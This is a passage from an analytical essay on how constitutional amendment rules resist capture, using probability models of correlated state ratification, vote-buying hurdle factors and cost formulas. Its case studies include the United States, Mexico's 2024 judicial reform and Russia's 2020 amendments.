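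Tsebelis found only a correlation between rigidity and amendment rates. He didn't control for anything else, so he can't rule out that cautious countries both choose strict rules and amend their constitutions rarely. His sample also contains only constitutions that were in force in 2013, so it leaves out any that countries had already replaced because the amendment rule was too strict. But Ginsburg and Melton's finding doesn't show that the rules have no effect. Their measure of culture probably includes some of the rules' effect, because a country may keep its amendment rule when it writes a new constitution.

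Earlier indexes may also have missed the effect because they measured only part of each amendment rule. Countries tend to use extra bodies and high thresholds as substitutes. According to Tsebelis, 89% of countries that need the consent of one body require at least two-thirds of its votes, compared with 63% of those that need two bodies and 52% of those that need three. Counting only the bodies therefore makes a constitution with one body and a high threshold look easy to amend.

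A rigid constitution also gives judges more room, because politicians who dislike a ruling can't easily amend the constitution to overturn it. Tsebelis cites a study by Santoni and Zucchini, which found that Italy's Constitutional Court challenged laws more often in periods when the core was larger. A faction that can't win the consent of enough bodies may therefore get much of what it wants from a few judges, and a strict amendment rule then protects their ruling.

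### What the index leaves out

Richard Albert, a constitutional law scholar, argues in *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* that rankings based on the written rules are too narrow, because politicians also follow unwritten norms and public reverence for a constitution can make people reluctant to change it. In *Changing the Rules*, Tsebelis quotes Albert's harsher claim, from his 2019 book on constitutional amendments, that studies of amendment difficulty are "doomed to failure". Tsebelis replies that norms make amendment easier in some countries and harder in others, so their effects largely cancel out in a comparison of a hundred countries. That is a reasonable defence of the average result, but Albert's objection still holds for anyone who wants to know how hard one particular constitution, such as that of the United States, is to amend.

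Tsebelis acknowledges a larger omission. His theory depends on both rules and preferences, but the index contains only the rules, apart from a comparison of party shares in the two chambers at the end of 2013. He gives the example of voters whose position lies between those of two chambers. They would approve anything that both chambers approved, so by the absorption rule a referendum adds no obstacle, yet it still adds 0.5 to the score. Conversely, when parties grow further apart, the core expands and amendment becomes harder, but the thresholds and most of the score stay the same. Tsebelis would like to include polarization, but he knows of no measure that works across countries and issues.

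There is some evidence that considering preferences as well as the formal rule improves predictions of constitutional amendment. Johanan Dor Mussel, in *Consensus or Deadlock at the Last Gate*, counts veto players from both the party system and the decision rule, so the same rule can produce few veto players in one legislature and many in another. Amendment was less likely in a given legislative period when there were more veto players, even after he controlled for the formal rule. In American states where amending the state constitution requires votes from both parties, amendments were more likely when the largest party held more of the seats.

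The number of legislatures doesn't affect the index either. Tsebelis gives the American states 0.75 because three-fourths of them must ratify, and he would give four states the same 0.75 if three had to agree. He would also give 0.75 to fifty states all controlled by the same party.

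## What happens when the bodies move together

An amendment's chances depend heavily on whether the fifty states decide separately or all follow one party. The difference comes from correlation, the degree to which the bodies whose consent is required say yes or no together because the same thing influences them. A simple probability model shows how much correlation matters.

### Fifty separate decisions

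Suppose a campaign has the same chance, *p*, of winning each state, and each state decides without regard to the others. The chance that one particular set of 38 states says yes and the other twelve say no is *p* multiplied by itself 38 times, then by (1 − *p*) twelve times. There are about 121 billion ways to choose the 38, so the chance of exactly 38 ratifications is 121 billion times that tiny product. Doing the same for 39 states, 40 states and so on up to 50, and adding the results, gives the chance of ratification:

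P(at least 38 of 50) = Σ C(50, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)⁵⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 38 to 50

C(50, k) is the number of ways to choose k states out of fifty.

With *p* at 0.6, the campaign is likely to win any given state, but it expects to win only 30 of the 38 it needs, and its chance of reaching 38 is about 1.3%. At 0.7 the chance is 22%, and at 0.8 it is 81%. The requirement therefore protects well against a campaign that is only somewhat persuasive, but poorly against one that most legislatures find hard to resist. A faction that raises its chance in each state from 60% to 80% raises its national chance about sixtyfold.

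Time also helps the campaign, because a state that refuses can vote again later and only has to ratify once. If a legislature has a one in four chance of ratifying in each of five independent sessions, it has a 76% chance of ratifying by the end. If every state has these odds, the amendment is more likely than not to succeed, although it would have had practically no chance in a single session. This is one reason a ratification deadline protects the existing text.

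### One cause for many votes

Suppose that half the time, a single national event or leader settles the matter, and all fifty states vote yes (with probability 0.6) or all vote no. The rest of the time they decide separately, as before. The chance of ratification is then half of 60% plus half of 1.3%, or about 31%. If the states always act as one, the chance is 60%, the same as if the country had one legislature.

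| Chance of winning each state | States always decide separately | One cause decides half the time | One cause always decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.02% | 25% | 50% |
| 60% | 1.3% | 31% | 60% |
| 70% | 22% | 46% | 70% |
| 80% | 81% | 81% | 80% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 95% | 90% |

Even a little correlation between the states weakens the safeguard. If a single cause decides the outcome in every state at once a tenth of the time, a campaign with a 60% chance in each state succeeds 7% of the time, five times as often as when the states always decide independently.

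The fifty states rarely all vote the same way, but partial agreement has a similar effect. Suppose that in half of all years the national mood favours the amendment and each state has an 80% chance of ratifying, while in the other half the mood is hostile and the chance is 40%. The average is still 60%, and within any one year the states decide separately. The amendment now succeeds about 41% of the time, almost always in a favourable year. For a faction that can wait for such a year, or create one, the ratification rule is a much weaker barrier than it would be if each state had a 60% chance every year.

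Correlation between states makes the campaign less likely to succeed when its chance in each state is above about 80%. A proposal with a 90% chance in every state is nearly certain to pass if the states decide independently, but it fails one time in ten if a single cause can defeat it everywhere.

The same reversal applies to a faction that wants to block an amendment. If it has a 40% chance of stopping the amendment in each state, it has a 98.7% chance of getting at least thirteen refusals when the states decide independently, but only a 40% chance when a common cause decides the outcome in all of them. For a very weak faction, with a 10% chance in each state, correlation raises the chance of blocking from 0.1% to 10%.

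Correlation within a state matters too, because two chambers must agree in every state but Nebraska. If a campaign has a 77% chance in each chamber and the chambers decide independently, it has a 60% chance in each state and a 1.3% chance nationally. If the second chamber follows the first, as Tsebelis's absorption rule predicts when the same party controls both, the chance in each state rises to 77% and the national chance to about 67%, even though legislators are no easier to persuade.

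The model leaves out a good deal, including that some states are easier to win than others and that a state that ratifies early can influence the next one. The figures show how the rule behaves under the stated assumptions and aren't forecasts for any actual amendment.

### The denominator problem

In *Constitutional Amendment Rules* (2011), the legal scholar Rosalind Dixon and the economist Richard Holden use similar reasoning to argue that Article V has become stricter as the country has grown, although its fractions haven't changed. They call this the denominator problem. Larger bodies, they say, take longer to deliberate and bargain, and are less likely to have an unusually favourable set of members by chance.

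They illustrate the second reason with coins. If every member tosses a coin to decide and two-thirds must say yes, an amendment passes 50% of the time in a body of three, 34% in a body of six, 19% in a body of twelve and less than 1% in a body of a hundred. Admitting new states protected the Constitution against weak proposals in the same way. If each state ratifies with probability *p* = 0.6, the chance of getting ten of the original thirteen is 17%, compared with 1.3% for 38 of fifty. But the new states slightly helped the strongest proposals. At *p* = 0.8, the chance rises from 75% to 81%.

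Tsebelis's theory implied that the extra states made hardly any difference, because he takes positions as given. Dixon and Holden treat positions as random draws. With thirteen draws, the pivotal state, whose vote completes a coalition, can have almost any position, so a coalition sometimes forms by luck. With fifty, its position is usually close to the expected one, so this happens less often.

*Amending the Constitution: Article V and The Effect of Voting Rule Inflation* (2009) estimates the size of the effect with a model in which people choose a policy and a voting rule before they know what they will want. Each person then draws a preferred policy at random on a line between 0 and 1, and a large enough coalition can change the policy. A low threshold exposes people to what the paper calls oppression, when a majority makes a change that hurts them badly, while a high threshold exposes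 them to blocking, when a small minority prevents a change that would help many. As the number of voters grows, the risk of landing in an oppressed minority falls and the risk of being blocked rises, so the best threshold, as a share of voters, falls. With one moderate setting for how much people fear a bad outcome, the best rule is unanimity for three voters and four out of five for five voters.

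To apply this to Article V, Dixon and Holden looked for the level of fear that would have made the original thresholds optimal. One value did so for both three-fourths of thirteen states and two-thirds of 26 senators. For the House, which then had 65 members, the same value gave 62% instead of the actual 67%. They considered that close enough, kept the value, and changed only the numbers of voters.

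| Body | Members in 1789 | Threshold in Article V | Members in 2008 | Equivalent threshold in 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate | 26 | 67% | 100 | 59% |
| House | 65 | 67% | 435 | 53% |
| States | 13 | 75% | 50 | 62% |

Under the adjusted rule, 31 states would be enough to ratify an amendment, so the Equal Rights Amendment, which had 35 ratifications when its time ran out, would have passed. Dixon and Holden also identify four proposals since 1973 that might have got further in Congress, including a balanced budget amendment. They admit that members vote differently when they know a proposal will fail, so past votes are an imperfect guide to how they would have voted under a lower threshold.

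The 53, 59 and 62% figures assume that the framers chose the best rule for their own time, which is generous given that the rule was a compromise reached after votes on other fractions failed. They depend even more on voters being independent, meaning that each voter's preference is a separate draw from the same distribution and nothing pushes many of them the same way. Dixon and Holden recognise this, and note that voting scores for members of Congress showed little sign of growing interdependence. But those scores end in 2008 and cover only Congress, so they can't settle how state legislatures behave.

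If each pair of *n* bodies has a correlation of *r*, a standard statistical formula implies that the share saying yes varies as much as it would among *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent bodies. With fifty states and a correlation of only 0.06, that is about thirteen. So a slight tendency to move together is enough to offset the whole growth in the number of states since 1789 and remove most of the case for a 62% threshold. At a correlation of 0.5, fifty states vary about as much as two independent ones.

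Dixon and Holden did find some evidence that larger legislatures amend their constitutions less often. Their 2011 study used yearly data on constitutional amendments in 41 American states, with 4,372 observations. States whose lower house was one standard deviation larger made 0.27 fewer amendments a year, nearly 15% below the average. The effect was weaker where a simple majority was enough, as the coin example predicts, because a larger body is no less likely than a small one to reach half. They also looked at the 1960s alone, when many states were changing their governments in similar ways, to check whether events common to all states explained the result. The effect remained but was weaker, and significant only at the 9% level.

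House sizes hardly changed over time, so the comparison is mostly between different states, and other differences between those states could explain the result. The study also concerns the members within one legislature, not the number of legislatures that must agree. Members of one house hear the same debates and often answer to the same party leaders, and Dixon and Holden describe them as at least "quasi-independent". Their evidence supports the idea that larger numbers can make amendment harder, but it does not support their estimate for the states.

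### How closely American states move together

Party control gives a rough measure of how likely the legislatures are to move together. After the elections of November 2026, Democrats controlled 24 legislatures and Republicans 22. In North Carolina, where NPR had left open the possibility of a tied senate, a recount confirmed a Republican majority of 26 to 24, according to apdillon's *Britt now 26th GOP senate seat after Hamm concedes*, so each party will hold one chamber. Georgia and Texas are also split. In Alaska, largely Democratic coalitions kept both chambers, according to KYUK's *With narrow margins and come-from-behind wins, new faces are set to join* (2026).

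That means a single party controls the whole legislature in 46 of the fifty states. If a coin toss decided which party held each chamber, about half of the 49 two-chamber legislatures would be split, but only three are, or four counting Alaska. So in most states the second chamber is not the separate check that Madison wanted.

The pattern is similar when governors are included. NPR, using a count from the National Conference of State Legislatures, reported that Democrats would control the governorship and both chambers in 22 states and Republicans in 17, with ten divided and Nebraska counted separately. In December, *Forget DC. Democrats will dominate state capitals in 2027* (Mathis, 2026) also put the Democratic figure at 22. If independent coin tosses decided control of the governorship and each chamber, one party would hold all three in about a quarter of states, or 12 of 49, rather than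 the actual 39. Governors can't veto ratification, but they can influence their party's legislators.

One-party state government has become more common. According to NCSL, an average of 20 states had divided governments in the 2000s and about 17 after the elections from 2010 to 2018. After 2022 there were ten, the fewest since 1952. The 2026 elections changed which party was ahead more than they changed this pattern. Before those elections, Republicans had one-party governments in 23 states, Democrats had them in 16, and 11 states were divided, according to Brookings' *In 2026 governor races local issues rival national trend* (2026).

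These figures mostly measure agreement within a state. The election results are better evidence of agreement between states. Democrats gained seats in nearly every state that voted for its legislature, including reliably Republican ones such as Utah and Florida. If state issues had mainly decided these contests, some states would have moved toward Democrats and others toward Republicans. Boston 25 News' *Democrats flip Georgia state House* (2026) reports that Democrats captured at least twelve chambers, the largest gain for either party since Republicans took 20 in 2010.

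Local causes still mattered. In southern Alaska, Brent Johnson, an independent, beat a Republican incumbent by about 60 votes in an area that Republicans had represented since 1991. He told a reporter that voters cared about school closures and fishing rules, and that the national mood had also helped. With a margin that small, any one of these factors could have decided the race.

Political scientists call this trend nationalization. Daniel Hopkins's *The Increasingly United States* (2018) found that Americans' votes for governor followed their votes for president much more closely than a few decades earlier, and that people paid less attention to state and local politics. Steven Rogers's *National Forces in State Legislative Elections* (2016) found that voters' opinion of the president affected state legislative races far more than their opinion of the legislature. This weakens one of the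 checks Suber relied on, because legislators who expect to win or lose with the president have less to fear from a single unpopular vote on ratification.

The US Senate shows the same trend over a longer period. Pew Research Center's *U.S. Senate has fewest split delegations since direct elections began* (2026) reports that 27 states had one senator from each party in the Congress of 1979–81. The number never fell below 20 between 1973 and 1994, but it is only three in the Congress that ends in January 2027. The next Congress will have ten. A national swing could explain that increase even if states aren't voting more independently, because a party that does well everywhere in a single year wins seats in states where the other party's senator isn't up for election.

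American states are therefore best described as two groups, each fairly uniform, that often oppose each other. An amendment that divides the parties has a close to zero chance of reaching 38 states, while one that both parties want has a high chance. The independent model fits neither case. A faction that captured the national leadership of one party might bring as many as 24 legislatures with it and would still be fourteen short. If it won over both parties, it could win 46. At present, the rivalry between the parties provides much of the protection that people usually credit to the separateness of the states.

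This protection isn't permanent. Democrats gained control of six legislatures in one election, and they would need several more elections of that size to reach 38. The rivalry also gives the parties little reason to check each other on a technical question that neither has taken a position on, and both could respond to the same donors, the same alarming event or the same AI systems.

### Mexico: one party in Congress and the states

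Mexico shows what happens when a single party holds enough of the bodies. A constitutional amendment there needs two-thirds votes in both chambers of Congress and approval from 17 of the 32 legislatures of the states and Mexico City. In February 2024 President Andrés Manuel López Obrador proposed having voters elect the country's judges, including Supreme Court justices. In June his party, Morena, and its allies won a two-thirds majority in the Chamber of Deputies and came within a few seats of one in the Senate. They also controlled about 27 of the 32 legislatures.

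The Chamber of Deputies approved the reform on 4 September by 359 votes to 135, meeting in a sports hall because striking court workers had blocked the entrance to its building. The coalition was one vote short of two-thirds of the full Senate, and an opposition senator, Miguel Ángel Yunes Márquez, provided the missing vote. The reform passed there by 86 to 41 in the early hours of 11 September. Oaxaca's legislature ratified it within hours, and more than half of the state legislatures had ratified it by the end of the next day. The government published the amendment on 15 September. The first judicial elections took place in June 2025, with a turnout of about 13%.

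Seventeen state legislatures approved a change to an entire branch of government in about two days, and nobody needed to bribe or threaten them. Morena had proposed the reform and had just won a national election, and many of its legislators no doubt supported it. But their reasons make little difference to anyone relying on the states as an obstacle. The reform's fate depended on one senator, and the requirement for state ratification would have mattered only if some of Morena's state legislators had broken with the party.

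When Mexican constitutional reforms fail, they fail in Congress. In April 2022, before Morena had its two-thirds majority, the Chamber of Deputies voted 275 to 223 for López Obrador's plan to strengthen the state electricity company, well short of the two-thirds it needed. In March 2026 the same chamber rejected an electoral reform from his successor, Claudia Sheinbaum, although her coalition nominally had the votes. Two small allied parties, the Greens and the Labour Party, refused to support changes that threatened the public funding and list seats they depend on, so the proposal never reached the states. These two parties were a greater obstacle than the 32 state legislatures because they had interests of their own, while most state legislators followed one leadership.

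### Russia: 85 parliaments in two days

In Russia, the consenting bodies depended on the person whose powers they were voting on. Under Article 136 of the constitution, an amendment to the chapters on the presidency and parliament needs the approval of two-thirds of the State Duma, three-quarters of the Federation Council and the legislatures of two-thirds of the federal units. In 2020 Russia counted 85 units, including Crimea and Sevastopol, which it had annexed from Ukraine in 2014, so an amendment needed the approval of 57 legislatures.

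President Vladimir Putin announced a package of amendments in January. On 10 March, during the second reading in the Duma, the legislator Valentina Tereshkova proposed disregarding his previous terms, which would let him run twice more and stay until 2036. The next day the Duma passed the package by 383 votes to none, with 43 abstentions, and the Federation Council passed it by 160 to one, with three abstentions. All 85 regional parliaments had approved it by 13 March, and Putin signed it on 14 March.

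Even if each parliament had a 95% chance of approving and decided separately, all 85 would approve only about 1.3% of the time. Unanimity is therefore evidence that something connected the decisions, but it doesn't show what, because a proposal that almost everyone wants would produce the same result. Fast ratification is ambiguous too. American states ratified the Twenty-sixth Amendment, which lowered the voting age to 18, in a hundred days in 1971, and nobody takes this as a sign of capture.

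In Russia the connection is easier to identify. Putin's party, United Russia, dominated most regional parliaments, and the president could dismiss regional governors. A different party, the LDPR, had won control of the Khabarovsk regional parliament in 2019, but that had not made the parliament independent of the Kremlin, and it approved the amendments too.

Putin then added a nationwide vote that the constitution didn't require. The pandemic delayed the vote, which ended on 1 July with an official result of 78% in favour on a turnout of 68%. Independent election analysts found statistical signs of large-scale fraud. The electorate of more than a hundred million people gave no more protection than the parliaments had, because the same government dominated television, ran the vote and counted the ballots.

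### The Fourteenth Amendment and military rule

The United States also has an example of a common cause, one that the central government imposed openly. Congress proposed the Fourteenth Amendment in June 1866, by 33 votes to 11 in the Senate and 120 to 32 in the House. The amendment made everyone born in the country and subject to its jurisdiction a citizen, promised equal protection of the laws and barred many former Confederate officials from office. Tennessee ratified it in July. Between October 1866 and February 1867, the other ten states of the former Confederacy all rejected it, most of them by overwhelming margins.

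There were 37 states after Nebraska joined in March 1867, so ratifying the Fourteenth Amendment took 28 states and ten refusals could block it. Ten Southern states had refused, as had Kentucky, Delaware and Maryland. The Southern refusals were correlated, coming from legislatures that shared the same recent history and that only white voters had elected.

Congress responded with the Reconstruction Act of 2 March 1867, passed over President Andrew Johnson's veto. The act divided the ten states into five districts, each under a military commander. To regain its seats in Congress, each state had to hold a convention elected by Black as well as white men, write a new constitution that permanently gave Black men the vote, and ratify the Fourteenth Amendment. The amendment also had to become part of the US Constitution.

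Arkansas ratified in April 1868 and Florida in June. North Carolina, South Carolina, Louisiana, Alabama and Georgia followed in July. Secretary of State William Seward certified the amendment on 28 July, counting Ohio and New Jersey, whose legislatures had voted to withdraw their ratifications. Virginia, Mississippi and Texas ratified in 1869 and 1870, when Congress made this a condition of their return.

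Congress won these states by changing who could vote for their legislators, not by persuading the legislators who had refused. It made the same offer to all ten states in a single law. A state had lost nothing by refusing in 1866, but one that refused now would remain under military government and have no representation in Congress.

Opponents of the amendment have long argued that ratification under these terms was void because states cannot consent under military rule. Whether it was capture is a harder question, because the definition depends on whom the legislatures represented. Black residents were a majority in South Carolina and Mississippi but could not vote for the legislatures that rejected the amendment. The legislatures that ratified it represented many more of the residents, though the army had supervised their election and the law had kept some former Confederate officeholders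 from voting.

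## What it costs to win over many bodies

Congress won over the ten Southern legislatures with a single law, backed by the army. Most campaigns have no army and must win legislatures one at a time, by persuading, paying or pressuring their members. Economists have worked out how the price depends on the number of bodies and on each body's rules. In their models, lobbies buy votes with money, but a payment can also represent a donation, a job or any other favour.

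### Bidding against an opponent

In the best-known model, two lobbies compete to buy legislators' votes on a bill. The lobby that wants the bill to pass makes its offers first. The opposing lobby sees those offers and makes its own, and each legislator takes the higher one. To win, the first lobby must offer enough that its opponent gives up. Myerson and Diermeier (1999), in *Bicameralism and Its Consequences for the Internal Organization of Legislatures*, define the hurdle factor as the amount the first lobby must spend divided by the amount its opponent would pay to stop the bill. If the hurdle factor is 3, the first lobby must spend three times as much.

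*Sequential Legislative Lobbying* (Le Breton, Sudhölter and Zaporozhets, 2012) gives a factor of 1.5 for a committee of three that decides by majority. Suppose the opponent would pay up to $10 million to stop the bill. It needs two members, so the lobby has to make every pair cost at least $10 million. It can do this by offering each member $5 million, or $15 million in all. If the committee had to be unanimous, any one member could stop the bill, so each would need an offer of $10 million and the factor would be 3.

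When all members have equal votes, the hurdle factor is the number of members divided by the size of the blocking minority. In a large chamber, it is about 2 under a simple majority rule, 3 under a two-thirds rule and 4 under a three-fourths rule.

Individual vetoes raise the price much more. A resolution of the UN Security Council needs nine of the fifteen votes and the consent of all five permanent members, so an opponent can stop it by buying one permanent member or seven of the other ten. A lobby that bids first to pass a resolution must therefore offer each permanent member the opponent's full stake and each of the others a seventh of it, which makes the factor 5 + 10/7, or about 6.43. A lobby that bids first to stop a resolution needs only the opponent's stake, a factor of 1. It can split that sum among the five permanent members, since anyone who wants the resolution must then outbid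 it for all five. Le Breton and colleagues calculate a factor of 6.20 for the council that existed until 1965, which had six non-permanent members and needed seven votes, so adding four members made little difference.

The same arithmetic works for Article V if each state counts as one seller. The hurdle factor was 3.25 with thirteen states, any four of which could block an amendment, and it is about 3.85 with fifty states, any thirteen of which can block. Under the Articles of Confederation, which required unanimity, it was 13. With a three-fourths requirement, the factor stays below 4 however many states join. If the lobby has to pay both chambers of each state separately, today's factor doubles to about 7.7, because the opponent can stop a state in either chamber and the lobby has to protect both. The exact figure is slightly lower because Nebraska has one chamber.

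These multiples assume an opponent willing to pay to stop the amendment. Without one, the lobby has only to overcome the legislators' own reluctance, but it may still have to pay more people than the number of votes it needs. *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences* (Louis-Sidois and Musolff, 2024) models a single buyer who doesn't know how much each committee member would dislike the result. When members vote simultaneously, a buyer who wants to be certain of winning has to bribe at least 50% more members than the number of votes required, so one who needs twenty votes would have to bribe at least thirty people. The counts of legislators needed to ratify or block an amendment are therefore minimums for a campaign that relies on payment.

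### How each chamber sets its price

A chamber can change its hurdle factor by changing its internal rules. If members let a leader decide, the lobby has to win over one person and the factor is 1. If they require two-thirds, or give several committees a veto, the factor rises. A higher factor brings members more money if the lobby pays, but makes the lobby more likely to give up. The main result of *Lobbying and Incentives for Legislative Organization* (Diermeier and Myerson, 1995) is that a chamber's best choice depends on whether the lobby has other chambers to pay.

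An invented example shows why. Suppose the lobby's opponent would pay $1 million to stop a bill. The legislators don't know how much the bill is worth to the lobby. They think there is a 90% chance that it would pay a total of $1 million. For totals of $2, $3, $4 and $5 million, they put the chances at 40%, 25%, 15% and 9%. The table gives a chamber's expected income in millions of dollars, which is its own factor multiplied by the chance that the lobby pays the total.

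| The chamber's own factor | No other chamber | Other chamber's factor is 1 | Other chamber's factor is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **0.90** | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.80 | **0.50** | **0.30** |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.27 |

A single chamber does best with a factor of 1, so its members hand the decision to a leader. If a second chamber also has a factor of 1, the first does best with 2, because doubling its own price raises the lobby's total bill by only half, from 2 to 3. The same is true for the second chamber, so both settle at 2. The lobby then has to pay 4 instead of 1, and the chance that it goes ahead falls from 90% to 15%.

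In this example, adding a second chamber more than doubles the price because the original chamber also changes its behavior. Myerson and Diermeier's 1999 article applies the same logic to a president's veto, which gives the lobby one more person to satisfy. The model fits a broad difference between the US Congress, with its powerful committees, and parliaments led by a strong prime minister, though that difference has other explanations.

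The total of 4 is also the factor for a single house that needs three-fourths of its votes. *The Bicameral Legislature*, a chapter on the economics of voting rules, doesn't use the bidding model but argues that a single house might need a three-fourths rule to match two simple-majority houses, if those two houses represent people on a significantly different basis.

An American state has less incentive to raise its price than a chamber of Congress does. A bill needs both chambers, whereas a constitutional amendment can be ratified even if twelve states refuse. A legislature that raises its price may lose the lobby's business to another state. The bidding model's support for the claim that more bodies make capture harder is therefore strongest when every body must consent.

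The economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort similarly argued that dividing a regulator's powers can make collusion with the regulated firm easier to prevent, because each official then knows less and has less discretion to use in the firm's favor. The argument depends on the officials remaining separate. If they share what they know and bargain together, the firm in effect faces a single regulator again.

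### When a second chamber doesn't help

In *Government Corruption and Legislative Procedures* (2003), the economist Cecilia Testa models a firm that faces voters instead of a rival lobby. The firm wants legislators to approve a public project at an inflated cost. Voters can punish legislators who agree by electing someone else, so the firm has to compensate those legislators for losing office. A second chamber gives the firm more legislators to compensate. This makes corruption harder when one party controls both chambers, but not necessarily when opposing parties control one each.

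Testa compared 43 democracies and found a pattern consistent with this. Having two chambers was associated with more corruption where parties were far apart and the chambers were likely to be under different control, and with less corruption where polarization was low. The result depends on several political features, and 43 countries is a small sample for estimating their combined effect.

Tsebelis's absorption rule implies that a second chamber held by the same party adds no further check, but the rule covers only legislators' preferences. Testa asks what it costs to get legislators to do something their voters will punish, and members of both chambers could lose their seats. In the 46 states where one party controls the legislature, the second chamber may do little to stop that party's own programme and still make bribery more expensive.

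A later paper, *Corruption and Bicameral Reforms* (Facchini and Testa, 2016), adds a limit on the number of legislative sessions, and even this protection can then fail. In its model, legislators most want an honest version of a bill, but would rather pass the lobby's costly version than nothing. With one chamber and plenty of time, a legislator who refuses the lobby can pass the honest version in the next session. With two chambers voting in turn and little time left, refusing may mean that no bill passes at all, so the lobby can offer legislators less. The cost of buying legislators therefore doesn't always rise with the number of bodies. When time isn't short, two chambers can still help, and the best arrangement gives them equal powers.

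Facchini and Testa use state budgets as an example, since missing the deadline can shut down the government. They also point to Nebraska, which voted in 1934 for a single-chamber legislature. Critics feared a "lobbyist's paradise", but the state ranks among the least corrupt in more recent data. One state isn't enough to show how a single chamber affects corruption, especially as Nebraska's legislature is also officially nonpartisan.

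A legislature that doesn't ratify usually keeps the constitution it already has, and nothing shuts down as it might when a budget fails to pass. The argument about time applies better when refusal is harmful in itself, as it was for the Southern states that would have remained under military rule.

A shortage of time and staff can also weaken a second chamber. In *Bicameralism Hinges on Legislative Professionalism*, the political scientists Brown and Garlick studied more than 180,000 bills in 44 states over ten years to see how often the second chamber passed a bill the first had approved. Chambers rejected each other's bills more often in professional legislatures, which have longer sessions, better pay and more staff. Session length was especially closely related to rejection. Most theories treat the ideological distance between the chambers as decisive, but it was only modestly related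 to rejection.

Utah's legislature, for example, passes an average of 462 bills in a session with 33 working days, and its members have no personal staff. Excluding estimated voting time, the typical successful bill gets 4.2 minutes on the floor of the chamber where it started and 2.2 minutes in the other. Senate rules require two floor votes on each bill, but 58% of successful House bills received only one there, compared with 33% of the Senate's own. Massachusetts, by contrast, has one of the most professional legislatures. In 2018 its Senate president held up a horse-racing bill to retaliate against the House speaker, and racing temporarily became illegal in the state.

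Brown and Garlick studied ordinary laws, and a constitutional amendment would probably get more attention than a typical Utah bill. A high approval rate could also mean that the chambers agree, although the researchers accounted for ideological distance. Their evidence still weakens the assumption that a lobby must pay to win over two chambers in every state. Where each chamber trusts the other to check its own bills, a lobby that wins the first may need to do little to win the second. They list Wyoming, North Dakota and South Dakota among the states with few legislative resources, and all three are among the thirteen smallest states.

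### Why an interest group would want an amendment

A lobby that wants a privilege, such as a subsidy or protection from competitors, can also seek it from Congress, a court or a regulator. Boudreaux and Pritchard (1993), in *Rewriting the Constitution*, argue that an interest group may pay much more for an amendment because it lasts longer. How much this is worth depends on how easily the group can stay organised and how much opposition it expects. A group that may soon fall apart has reason to seek an amendment while it can, whereas one that expects to remain strong can defend an ordinary law every year.

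Under Article V, they argue, an amendment can pass only if nearly everyone agrees or if those who would lose are too scattered to organise. The second case resembles the bidding model without an opponent, where a high hurdle factor doesn't stop the lobby because nobody is bidding against it. Requiring many bodies to consent protects scattered losers only if some of those bodies will object on their behalf.

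Boudreaux and Pritchard don't think Article V has served the public well. It has kept both factions and the majority from controlling the Constitution. They say that the first ten amendments restrained the government while the later seventeen expanded it, which they attribute to interest groups and to Congress's control over proposals. The Twenty-seventh Amendment doesn't fit this pattern well, because it delays changes in congressional pay until after an election. Their point about alternatives to amendment is stronger, because a rule that makes an amendment too hard for a faction to win may only divert the faction to a court or a regulator.

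### Fixed and per-body costs

Vote-buying models treat every payment as local, because money given to a senator in Ohio does nothing in Oregon. Real campaigns also have costs that don't depend on the number of bodies, such as polling, legal research and writing the main arguments. If *F* is the fixed cost, *m* the cost of each further body and *n* the number of bodies, the total cost is:

Total cost = F + m × n

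The table uses invented figures, in millions of dollars. The local campaign sends its own lobbyists to every state capital. The central campaign spends heavily at the start on reusable material and tools.

| Bodies to win | Local campaign (F = 2, m = 3) | Central campaign (F = 10, m = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 10.2 |
| 13 | 41 | 12.6 |
| 38 | 116 | 17.6 |
| 50 | 152 | 20 |

The central campaign costs about twice as much as the local one for one state, but it is cheaper for three or more and costs less than a sixth as much for 38. Winning 38 states instead of one adds 111 to the cost of the local campaign but only 7.4 to the cost of the central one. Requiring more bodies therefore adds protection equal to the per-body cost multiplied by the number of extra bodies. If AI systems take over work from local staff, *m* falls and this protection shrinks, even though the amendment rule stays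 the same.

The number of bodies in the formula should be the number a campaign has to win separately. If a party leader can get 24 legislatures to ratify, winning all of them takes about as much effort as winning one. Mexico's ruling party needed little extra effort for each of the 17 state legislatures that ratified its judicial reform.

States also differ in how much they cost to win, and a campaign will skip the most expensive ones. Suppose a central campaign has a fixed cost of 10, and winning a state costs 0.2 in 38 states and 3 in the twelve that resist. The campaign needs only 38 states, so it ignores the twelve and spends 17.6 in total. If twenty states resist, it has to win eight of them, and the total rises to 40. Resistant states therefore add nothing to the campaign's cost until there are thirteen of them, the number that can block an amendment.

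The formula doesn't capture how some risks grow, such as the risk of betrayal that worried Madison's plotters. If each state independently adds a 3% chance that someone exposes the scheme, the chance of exposure across 38 states is about 69%. If software replaces most of the accomplices and the chance falls to 0.5% per state, the overall chance is about 17%. Exposure in one state can also ruin the campaign everywhere, so a faction may care more about this risk than about money.

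When each body is hard to win over, honest reformers are hindered too. *Social Capital, Institutional Rules, and Constitutional Amendment Rates* treats the difficulty of coordinating, negotiating and deciding as a barrier to any amendment. It suggests that where this difficulty is very high, social capital (citizens' trust in one another and habit of cooperating) may be necessary for an amendment but not enough to produce one.

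The same formula applies to people defending the legislatures against capture. They can stop an amendment by protecting only thirteen states, provided they can choose which ones and make them secure. If both sides have the local campaign's costs, the defenders pay 41 and the attackers 116. If both have the central campaign's costs, the defenders pay 12.6 and the attackers 17.6, so the defenders' advantage is much smaller. If only the attackers have the central campaign's costs, they pay 17.6 while the defenders still pay 41. With 17.6, the defenders could protect only five states.

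The defenders spend more if they don't know where the faction will strike. Watching all 50 states costs 152 at the local rates and 20 at the central ones. The defenders are worse off still when the faction wants to block an amendment, because they have to protect 38 states while the faction needs only 13. If the faction has the central campaign's costs and the defenders have the local campaign's, the faction spends 12.6 and the defenders spend 116.

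## How the Anti-Saloon League won the states for Prohibition

The Anti-Saloon League, a private lobby, won ratification of the Eighteenth Amendment in 46 of the 48 states at a time when campaigning in each extra state took more speakers, printing and train journeys. It kept the cost of each state campaign down by working through Protestant churches, which already had buildings, members and a weekly audience in nearly every legislative district.

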